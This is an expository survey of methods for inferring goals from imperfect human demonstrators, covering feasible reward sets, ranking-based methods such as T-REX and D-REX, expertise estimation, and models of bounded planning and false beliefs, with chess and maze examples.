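No chess player is perfect, so a method for learning from people should not need a perfect expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each demonstrator, the analyst declares a limit ε on how far they fall short of the best possible result. This gives each demonstrator a set of feasible reward functions, and the method keeps only the functions that belong to every set.

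To write this down, let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with earlier steps counting more than later ones. The policy's average reward is then r·d, the sum of r(s, a) · d(s, a) over all situations and actions. A demonstrator's shortfall under r is

shortfall(r, d) = (largest r·d′ that any policy can reach) − r·d

and a reward function survives if shortfall(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k. Kim and colleagues also require all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. Otherwise, shrinking the rewards would make any shortfall as small as one liked.

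In this example, a single situation has three actions, A, B and C. Player 1 always plays A and is at most 0.1 short of the best. Player 2 always plays B and is at most 0.3 short. The table shows tests of five reward functions.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Player 1's shortfall (limit 0.1) | Player 2's shortfall (limit 0.3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | Survives |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Player 2 rules it out |
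| 0.45, 0, 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Player 2 rules it out |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Survives |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Survives |

The second reward function fits Player 1's behaviour. Player 2, though weaker, rules it out, because B can't be worthless if someone who always plays it is only slightly short of the best. The fourth reward function still fits both players, even though its best action is C, which neither ever takes. The last one makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

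If all possible triples of rewards count equally, player 1's behaviour is consistent with 40 per cent of them, and adding player 2's reduces this to 17 per cent. Action A is best in 83 per cent of the triples consistent with player 1, but in only 68 per cent of those consistent with both players, because player 2's behaviour mostly rules out triples in which A is far better than B. The second player therefore tells the analyst a good deal about how much the actions differ, but less about which is best.

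Kim and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow the set further. One is to require that actions nobody took be worse than the best action by some margin, which excludes the fourth triple. This is risky if we want to outperform the demonstrators, because a strong move that no weak player considers would count as bad. Another is to add known performance gaps, such as "player 1 does better than player 2 by at least 0.1", which excludes the last triple.

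To select one reward function from the set, they use a baseline policy that the analyst knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They choose the r that maximises

r · (average of the demonstrators' d − baseline's d)

In the three-action example, with random choice as the baseline, this gives C a reward of 0. But every reward function from (0.45, 0.55, 0) to (0.65, 0.35, 0) then ties for first place, so the rule doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

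### How close do the surviving goals come?

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set, since it only adds a condition. Kim and colleagues' shrinkage theorem gives a case in which the set definitely becomes smaller. Let n be the number of situation–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. The set shrinks if

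ε_new < α / n

The proof uses a reward function that assigns 1/n to each pair already visited and nothing to any other. It fits all the earlier demonstrators perfectly but puts the new one α/n short of optimal. This exceeds the new demonstrator's declared limit, ε_new, which rules the function out. In the example, player 2 spends all their time on an action that player 1 never takes, so α = 1 and n = 1, and the shortfall of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.3. In general, the set of surviving reward functions shrinks if and only if at least one of them would put the new demonstrator more than ε_new short of optimal. The true reward function stays in the set as long as all the declared limits are true.

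A smaller set may still contain reward functions that are badly wrong. To measure this, Kim and colleagues take the policy that is truly best, with frequencies d\*, and find its largest shortfall under any surviving reward function. They call this the gap. A gap of 0 means that every surviving reward function makes the best policy optimal. Their first bound is

gap ≤ min ( ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε )

where the minimum is over all demonstrators and all weighted averages of them, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the differences between their frequencies and those of the best policy. In other words, the surviving goals are nearly right if some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost like the best policy and has a small limit. If A is truly best in the three-action example, player 1 already behaves perfectly, so the gap is at most 0.1. The triple (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) reaches exactly that.

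The second bound doesn't need anyone close to the best policy. It says that the gap is at most δ if the demonstrators together can expose every seriously wrong reward function. For each r̃ that puts the best policy more than δ short, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward function r′ that makes the best policy optimal, such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ shortfall(r′, d_k) ≤ ε_k

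The second condition means that under r′, demonstrator k has nearly used up their limit. The first means that r̃ widens the difference between the best policy and k. Adding up the pieces gives

shortfall(r̃, d_k) ≥ shortfall(r̃, d\*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d\* − d_k) + shortfall(r′, d_k) > δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k

and so k's limit rules out r̃. The third row of the table works like this. If r′ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), player 2's shortfall under (0.45, 0, 0.55) is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.55, which is well over the limit. A player who always makes the wrong choice has thus helped to exclude a false goal about an action that neither player took. The triple (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) escapes because it makes A no better than B, so player 2 has plenty of room left.

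This second result is more encouraging for human data, but it requires limits close to the demonstrators' true shortfalls. If the limits are too generous, false goals can still fit the demonstrations.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that can move the player to another square. Demonstrators who didn't know about a portal acted as if it weren't there. Each demonstrator supplied 100 paths of 40 steps, and the declared limit was 0.1 for all of them. Kim and colleagues compared the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely under a Boltzmann model.

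The table gives the shortfall of the truly best policy under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 maps. Lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal, all different | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

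In the first row, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and so is perfect. The second row is a better test because no demonstrator knows more than one portal. The feasible-set method still improved about ninefold as demonstrators were added, while the maximum-entropy method hardly changed. A reward function that mainly rewards one demonstrator's route is ruled out because it would make the others look too far from optimal. The remaining reward functions presumably reward something all the demonstrators achieve, such as reaching the corner.

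However, a reward function that gives the same reward for everything would score a perfect 0 on this measure, since it makes every policy optimal. The scores show that choosing the best policy isn't a mistake under the inferred reward functions, but not how well a program would learn that policy from them.

The second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer was a list of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. They tested whether the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward would be credited with 50 per cent of these comparisons. The feasible-set method won 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Averaged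 over all numbers of demonstrators, it won 70.2 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for maximum entropy.

The comparison favours the feasible-set method in one respect. The method treats its baseline as worse than the demonstrations, and the baseline here was an answer with the placeholder in every position. Because the demonstrators' errors consisted of that same placeholder, the baseline showed which parts of their answers were wrong. The maximum-entropy method did not have this information, and most of the tool calls it learned from were placeholders.

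### Extrapolating from a ranking

An analyst who can't say how far short each demonstrator falls may still know who did better than whom. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and R(i) is the total for demonstration i. Training adjusts the network to predict the ranking with the formula

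P(j is better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a program that maximises it is unlikely to do much better than the demonstrators. T-REX only requires that better demonstrations receive more reward than worse ones. If the weakest player in the block-breaking game Breakout clears five bricks and the best clears thirty, a reward for clearing bricks fits the ranking, and a program that maximises this reward can clear a hundred.

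Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from a program at different stages of its training, ranked them by their true scores, and hid the score display from the network that inferred a reward from the ranking. A new program then learned to maximise that reward. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the new program scored 221. The new program's scores are the best of three training runs.

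The other results show that a high score does not prove that the program recovered the goal. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, although the program still lost by less than the best demonstration did. In Q\*bert, the score rose from 800 to over 32,000 even though the inferred reward predicted the true scores poorly. The program had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

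T-REX also learned from human novices, ranked by their true scores, and beat the best of them in three of five games. The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated walking task, the method still worked when about 15 per cent of the pairs were ranked wrongly. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, they agreed with the true scores on between 63 and 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For some simulated robots, ranking a learner's attempts from earliest to latest, on the assumption that the learner was improving, worked about as well as ranking them by score.

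*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) then replaced the ranking of demonstrators with an artificial one. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy by behavioural cloning. It then makes the policy act at random some of the time and ranks the results from least to most random. This assumes that the demonstrators do better than chance and that noise worsens performance. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, again counting only the best of three runs.

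D-REX shows that a method can learn a lot from demonstrators of a single skill level with the weak assumption that people achieve their goals more often than chance would. But if most of the demonstrators fall for the pawn capture, so does the cloned policy, and adding noise makes the capture rarer. A method that treats whatever disappears with noise as valuable would therefore tend to reward the blunder. A second skill level would help because ranking games by players rated 1900 above games by players rated 1100 counts against the capture, which is rarer in the better games.

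The theory in the D-REX paper supports using rankings. A complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible reward functions than knowing only the best policy, and often leaves fewer. If each comparison ruled out a random half of the candidates, seven would eliminate about 99 per cent, though real comparisons aren't random in this way. The paper also proves that a program will beat its demonstrators on average if they fall short of the best possible result by more than an amount that grows with the errors in the inferred reward. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but that doesn't make their goal easier to infer.

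### Where likelihood and ranking stay wrong

Kim and colleagues constructed examples in which their own bound guarantees an almost correct answer while the other methods remain badly wrong. The example for the maximum-entropy method has two actions, A and B. One good demonstrator nearly always plays A and has a tiny limit. Many bad demonstrators always play B, and their limit of 1 allows any reward function, so the feasible set depends entirely on the good demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method instead adds up everyone's evidence. It can use a low β to reduce the weight of each bad demonstrator, but not to zero, so enough of them will outweigh the good one and make B look better.

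This is a weakness of treating inference as a vote, though the proof fixes each β in advance from the declared limits. A method that estimates reliability from the data might assign the values differently.

The construction against ranking is less convincing. It has three actions, of which A is best. One demonstrator plays A, two nearly always play B, and one plays C. The ranking method receives three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the one who plays C. Two of these comparisons mainly favour B, so the method gives all the reward to B and none to A. The comparisons leave out that the demonstrator who plays A is better than the two who play B. If those two comparisons are added, the same formula gives all the reward to A. The feasible-set method, meanwhile, receives a limit of 0 for the demonstrator who plays A, which identifies A as optimal. The example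 proves that incomplete comparisons can mislead a ranking method, but not that a complete ranking would.

Kim and colleagues make a better case for limits when demonstrators have different specialities. If one player is strong in openings and another equally strong in endgames, there may be no ranking to learn from, but each can still have a limit.

### Estimating skill without labels

Limits and rankings both have to come from somewhere. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tried to do without them. Their method, ILEED, knows which player made each move but not how good the players are. It assumes that they all try to follow one optimal policy π\* and otherwise choose at random:

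π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / (number of actions)

Here ρ_i(s) is player i's expertise in situation s, from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play. It depends on how well the player's skills match those the situation requires, so a player can be stronger in some kinds of position than in others. ILEED learns the skills and the optimal policy together by making the recorded actions as likely as possible. In tests on simulated and real robot tasks, grid worlds and chess endgames, it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average.

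The formula can't always separate style from error. If there are two possible moves, an expert who deliberately plays the first 80 per cent of the time behaves identically to someone who always intends the first but chooses at random 40 per cent of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method finds the right policy if it is given the skills each situation calls for, those skills overlap enough between situations, and the players' errors are random in the way the formula assumes.

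Chess players don't meet that last condition. In a position with 30 legal moves, the formula gives each move a probability of only about 3 per cent when the player has no expertise. It can represent a blunder that half of all weak players make only by treating the blunder as part of the optimal policy. ILEED also recovers a policy, not a reward function, so even a perfect result wouldn't explain why to play that way.

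The follow-up by Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, does infer a reward function. In one simulated test, its policies did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested ILEED on non-random errors. They built six artificial demonstrators by mixing the actions of a fully trained simulated robot with those of a partly trained one, in different proportions. ILEED did better than plain behavioural cloning in five of eight tests and worse in three, mostly by small margins. Their own method, LEOS-IL, earned at least nearly twice as much reward as ILEED in every test, although it could also practise in the simulation, which ILEED could not.

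LEOS-IL trains a network to guess which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the guesses to work out which actions are typical of the better demonstrators. When the share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across demonstrators, it sorted good actions from bad with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. When the share ranged only from 5 to 15 per cent, 21 to 57 per cent of the actions it first labelled good were bad, though further training corrected most of these errors. This is direct evidence that a wide spread of skill helps, although the group with the narrower range was also much weaker overall.

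Even when the demonstrators' skill varies widely, LEOS-IL can label good behaviour as bad and vice versa. The data show two kinds of behaviour mixed in different proportions, but not which kind is good. This is the reversed explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, arising in practice. Pan and colleagues solve it by asking an expert to check a few of the labels and reversing them all if most are wrong. They used five checks in their main experiments, but found that one worked about as well.

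### One task, several strategies

Skill isn't the only way in which players with a shared goal differ. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players who all want to win but play in different styles. Their method, MSRD, writes the reward function behind strategy i as a sum:

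R_i = R_task + α_i · R_strategy,i

Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD) combines a task reward, which all the demonstrators share, with a reward specific to each strategy. Training penalises large strategy rewards, so whatever the strategies have in common tends to end up in the task reward. MSRD requires each demonstration to be labelled with its strategy, and it assumes that every demonstrator is close to optimal at the task.

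In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning the pole left or right, the inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one. A standard method that fitted a single reward function to all the demonstrations reached 0.51. For a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled forward, the correlation was 0.943, against 0.89 for the standard method. These tests suited the method well, because the simulated demonstrators had learned by maximising the kind of reward it assumes, a task reward plus a bonus for being different.

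Chen, Paleja and colleagues also had ten people guide a robot arm to return table tennis balls with three kinds of stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. The learned task reward was higher for the original, successful returns than for versions the researchers had altered to look like misses. But they had kept only recordings of successful returns, so the experiment did not test whether the method could tell if a person's miss was an error or a preference.

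MSRD could help with the player who always attacks the king. It would put the attacking into that player's strategy reward and the goal of winning, which attackers and defenders share, into the task reward. With players of mixed skill, however, a mistake that everyone makes would look like part of the task, and one player's bad habit would look like a personal taste. Chen, Paleja and colleagues leave separating such errors to future work, and suggest modelling them as personal additions to the reward. That may predict behaviour well, but it would represent a weakness in the same way as a style.

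### Who decides what counts as success?

Saying that a player is "at most 0.3 short", or ranking one demonstration above another, makes little sense without some idea of what the player is trying to achieve. One could therefore object that these methods rely on part of what they are meant to find. In the experiments, the rankings did contain information about the goal. T-REX learned from demonstrations that the researchers had sorted by the game's own score, and the paid workers who ranked videos had first read a description of the game's aim. In chess, an analyst would probably use ratings, which come from wins and losses.

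The best reply is that judging behaviour is often much easier than specifying what makes it good. The judges of the Minecraft competition could compare two waterfalls without a reward function for beauty. A driving instructor can probably say that one pupil is nearly ready for the test and another isn't, without being able to list everything that makes driving good. Pan and colleagues needed only one correct judgement to tell good behaviour from bad throughout a dataset, although this worked because their data contained just two kinds of behaviour. Limits can also be generous, because setting them too high keeps the true goal in the feasible set, along with more false ones.

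An inaccurate limit can admit false rewards or exclude the true ones. Suppose the true rewards in the three-action example are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so that player 2 is exactly 0.3 short. If the analyst sets a limit of 0.6, the false triple (0.6, 0, 0.4) survives along with the true one. If the analyst sets it at 0.2, the true triple is ruled out. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data, though measuring performance also requires a standard of success.

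An analyst also gets no warning when a limit is too tight, because the feasible set never becomes empty. A reward function that assigns the same value to everything satisfies any set of limits. For the same reason, the analyst gets no warning when the demonstrators have different goals. Suppose player 1 wants A, player 2 wants B, and each is perfect at getting what they want. An analyst who gives both a limit of 0.1 will conclude that A and B are worth almost the same to everyone. In Minecraft, the analyst could mistake a builder and an adventurer with strong, opposite preferences for two people who hardly care.

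## Does modelling how people plan separate mistakes from aims?

Toddlers can often tell what someone was trying to do even if they have only seen the person fail. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five unfamiliar toys. One group watched an adult try and fail three times to do something with each toy. For instance, he tried to pull a dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end. When these children were given the toys, they completed the intended action with an average of 4.0 of the five, compared with 3.8 for children who had seen him succeed, 1.2 for those who had seen no demonstration, and 1.0 for those who had seen him handle the toys in other ways.

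A policy cloned from the failed attempts would learn to let its hand slip. Nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the toys in other ways copied at least one of his arbitrary actions, so the children weren't simply ignoring his movements. They also seem to have needed a person to attribute an aim to. In a second experiment, 60 per cent of children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person fail to, but only 10 per cent did so after watching a mechanical device make the same movements. The children apparently assumed that people are trying to achieve something, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't supply such assumptions.

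Some of the effect may come from the toys themselves. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, showed some infants only how each toy looked before and after the adult's actions, which were hidden behind a screen. Others saw the relevant parts of the toy close together. Both groups performed as many of the intended acts in 20 seconds as infants who had watched failed attempts. A child who sees a loop next to a peg may think of hanging one on the other without considering what the adult wanted. Similarly, someone watching a chess game may guess a player's aim just by noticing a good move on the board.

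Several research groups have tried to give programs a similar ability by modelling how people plan. The limits and rankings in the previous section describe how well someone did. A model of planning is also meant to explain what went wrong, so that it can predict which mistakes a person with a given goal would make.

### When the right move is hard to find

Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of an error depends only on how much value the agent loses by making it. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is the same length as before but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann model can't explain this, because the value of each star and the length of each route haven't changed. An agent that can look only a few steps ahead would behave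 this way. Someone who understood this limit could help by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star, rather than concluding that the agent's tastes had changed.

Their method, the latent inference budget model, assumes that people search for a good action and stop when they run out of budget. All players share one reward function R, but each group i, such as a rating band, has its own distribution of budgets pᵢ(b). At each decision, a player draws a budget b, searches for b steps, and chooses an action according to what the search has found. An observer doesn't see the budget, so the predicted probability of an action is an average over all of them:

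πᵢ(a | s) = Σ_b pᵢ(b) · π(a | s; R, b)

When R is unknown, training adjusts it together with the budget distributions to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues therefore use search methods that can give an answer at any point, so one 20-step search also shows what a player would have done after any smaller number of steps.

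Modelling how people plan can explain the pawn capture that most players rated 1100 fall for. If the refutation comes three moves later, a player who looks two moves ahead will take the pawn while trying to win. A player who simply likes taking pawns would do the same, but only that player would still take the pawn if the refutation were easier to see.

| Player | Refutation comes on the next move | Refutation comes three moves later |
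|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, looks two moves ahead | Leaves the pawn | Takes the pawn |
| Wants to win, looks five moves ahead | Leaves the pawn | Leaves the pawn |
| Wants pawns for their own sake | Takes the pawn | Takes the pawn |

Positions of varying difficulty can separate a mistake from a preference, which even a million games from one position could not do. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) turns this idea into a research method by choosing the environments in which people's behaviour should reveal most about how they plan.

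The reversed player, who wants to lose and plans badly, isn't in the table because the model assumes that a player's search always favours actions that score well under R. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but it doesn't come from the data.

### Inferred budgets in mazes, conversation and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method had to infer both the rewards and how far ahead each agent could look from the agents' movements, then predict their next actions in new situations.

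The model that inferred each agent's planning budget, meaning how many steps ahead it looked, predicted 44 per cent of the actions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between the agents, although one looked 20 times as far ahead as another.

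Jacob and colleagues suggest that, because the inferred budgets were nearly right, the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. Some must also have come from chance, since the agents chose partly at random and even a perfect model would have missed some of their actions. The paper compares the inferred budgets with the true ones, but not the rewards, so it's unclear how wrong the rewards were. Still, the method recovered competence better than goals even under ideal conditions, where the researchers had generated the behaviour with the same model they fitted.

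They also studied a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker names the colour, while a more careful one considers how the listener will understand the word given the other two colours. Across 46,994 rounds between people, the method inferred that the least successful pairs had purely literal speakers and that the more successful pairs mixed the two approaches. A Boltzmann model showed no such clear pattern, yet the two models identified the intended colour from the speaker's words almost equally often (84.0 and 83.9 per cent). Models that predict equally well can therefore lead to very different conclusions about a person.

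In chess, the budget was the number of positions that a tree search examined before choosing a move. Imitation without search matched 42.06 per cent of people's moves. Giving everyone the same search budget raised this to 43.64 per cent, and fitting a distribution of budgets to each rating band raised it to 44.17 per cent. About three quarters of the total improvement came from adding search rather than from fitting the budgets. A rival model matched 43.77 per cent by fitting how closely players at each rating stick to habitual moves, instead of how long they search.

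The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, which supports the idea that they measure something like how much people think. But the method did not have to infer what the players wanted, because Jacob and colleagues first trained a network on about 6 million moves to estimate how good each position was, before fitting the budgets. The chess results are good evidence that a model of search can measure competence when the goal is known. The evidence that it can infer an unknown goal comes only from the simulated mazes, where it seems to have inferred goals less well than budgets.

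A newer method lets planning depth vary between situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026) models each decision as a mixture of policies with different planning depths. It assumes that all the policies share one reward function, which contains no potential shaping. Both assumptions make the goal easier to identify, but they would hide a real change in a person's goals between situations.

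### Looking ahead, overlooking and misjudging

Weak play can have causes other than a small search budget. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is much simpler than chess but still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

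Van Opheusden and colleagues' model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and giving each pattern a weight. It then explores the most promising continuations and drops those that score badly. It leaves out some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might. The researchers fitted the weights, the amount of search and the rate of oversights separately for each of 40 people. The fitted models predicted 40.8 per cent of these people's moves in games left out of the fitting.

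Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents and improved by about 90 Elo points. Based on the model, deeper planning raised their rating by 36 points and fewer oversights raised it by 46, while slightly worse pattern weights lowered it by about 7. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning and attention also improved with practice. So did the pattern weights, perhaps because these users started with worse ones.

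In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but didn't play noticeably better. Under the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

Response times and eye movements provide independent evidence that people search somewhat as the model does. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to people's moves, but its predictions also correlated with how long people took over each move (0.35 on average) and where they looked on the board (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but we would not expect a model that merely reproduced people's moves to predict their eye movements.

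In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied people who physically corrected a moving robot arm. The timing of a correction helped predict early on where the person wanted the arm to go, but it did little to identify the exact requirements of the task.

The rules of the board game define winning, so Van Opheusden and colleagues could compare a player's evaluation of a position with its actual value. This let them treat poor pattern weights as misjudgements rather than a taste for certain patterns. An observer who didn't know the rules could easily mistake the same weights for a reward function.

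### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Some methods are not given the goal in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) considers mazes with doors, keys and three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, an agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It should have collected two more keys first, and now it can't reach the gem.

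An observer who assumes good planning will be misled by this. Suppose an agent with good foresight would open that door 2 per cent of the time if it wanted the blue gem, and 10 per cent of the time if it wanted either of the others. If the three gems start out equally likely, seeing the agent open the door lowers the probability that it wants the blue gem to 9 per cent. Now suppose the observer knows that the agent plans only a few steps ahead and would open the door 60 per cent of the time if it wanted the blue gem, but still 10 per cent of the time if it wanted either of the others. The probability that it wants the blue gem then rises to 75 per cent. The mistake is now evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because an agent with another goal would be unlikely to make it.

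Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that an agent searches for a limited time, heads for a promising place it has found, and plans again when it gets there. Their program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As new actions arrive, it extends the plans, gives less weight to hypotheses that predicted different actions, and tries replacements.

In the gem mazes, the program ranked the right goal first in 74 per cent of cases after seeing a quarter of the actions. A Boltzmann method did so in 44 per cent, even though it was given in advance the situations that would come up. After three quarters of the actions, the Boltzmann method was slightly ahead, with 80 per cent against 74. So modelling the planning mainly helped the program recognise the goal early.

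The new program's guesses were also more like people's than the Boltzmann method's were. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which involved detours or failure, and judged which gem was the agent's goal. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method's. When an agent turned back to fetch a second key, people and the program quickly revised their guesses about its goal. The Boltzmann method did so slowly because it treats turning back as a fairly likely slip.

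Most of the tests used simulated agents, many of which planned exactly as the program assumed. But the program also did well on the behaviour of five real people. After three quarters of their actions, it identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In a task of building words from lettered blocks, it identified the right word 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

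In all these tests, the program chose from a list of 3 to 20 goals. Each was something the agent might sensibly want, and none was "waste a key" or "get stuck behind the first door". If the list had included getting stuck, the behaviour of an agent that got stuck would have fitted that goal at least as well as the goal of getting the blue gem. The program could recognise the failure as a mistake partly because the list didn't include it as a goal.

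*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the fixed list of goals with short computer programs that describe what a robot's demonstrator is trying to do, including intermediate steps, their order and where objects should end up. The method can then infer a goal that nobody listed beforehand, but it needs another way to reject a program that describes a mistake as the aim.

### Good plans based on false beliefs

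A person may plan well but be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model this by assuming that people choose actions according to what they expect to happen. The value of action a in situation s is then

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)] over the next situations s′ that the person expects

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The usual methods calculate this average using what would really happen. Reddy and colleagues use the person's beliefs, which they infer from the person's actions. A chess player who overlooks a reply also fits this description, because they act as though the opponent could not play it.

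If both a person's beliefs and their reward are unknown, many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Someone who drives into a lake may want to be in the lake or may believe there is a road there. Reddy and colleagues therefore observe people on tasks where the reward is known, infer their beliefs, and then use those beliefs to infer rewards on new tasks. They need several known tasks because, with only one, they might infer that the person believes every action leads straight to the goal, which would make any behaviour look sensible.

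In a simulated grid world, this method recovered accurate rewards from agents with false beliefs, while standard inverse reinforcement learning did not. A third method, which inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues link this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then worked out what each player expected an action to do and chose the action that would actually have that effect. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose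 from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The improvement doesn't prove that the inferred beliefs were right. Players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also look as though they expected a slower game. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could have helped players whether they misunderstood the physics or reacted too slowly.

False beliefs also make it harder to predict what someone will do elsewhere. Two drivers might both head towards a lake, one because she wants to reach it and the other because he wrongly thinks there is a road there, but they will behave differently once they see a map. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on some internal model of the world and derive theoretical bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do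 in a new environment.

### The best predictor can have the wrong goal

All these methods specify in advance what kind of mistake people make. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to learn how simulated agents plan. Their results differed sharply between predicting behaviour and recovering the goal.

The table shows their results for a short-sighted agent on a grid. The first column of numbers gives the share of the agent's actions that each method predicted on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The second shows how useful the inferred reward function was, measured as the share of the largest possible true reward that a perfect planner collected when pursuing the inferred rewards.

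| Method | Actions predicted | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm, assumed in advance | 20.4% | 87.5% |
| Neural network trained to plan optimally, then fixed | 54.1% | 82.8% |
| Neural network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted to the agent | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Neural network with no initial training in planning | 62.8% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the agent's actions learned almost nothing useful about its goal, while the least accurate predictor recovered the goal best. The exact algorithm predicted no better than guessing among the five possible actions.

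The last network had to learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch. Its training didn't require high rewards to mark places worth reaching, so it could use the reward numbers as an arbitrary code for predicting actions. A perfect planner maximizing those rewards would then go to the wrong places. The other two networks had first learned how a good planner acts, which tied their reward numbers to places worth reaching.

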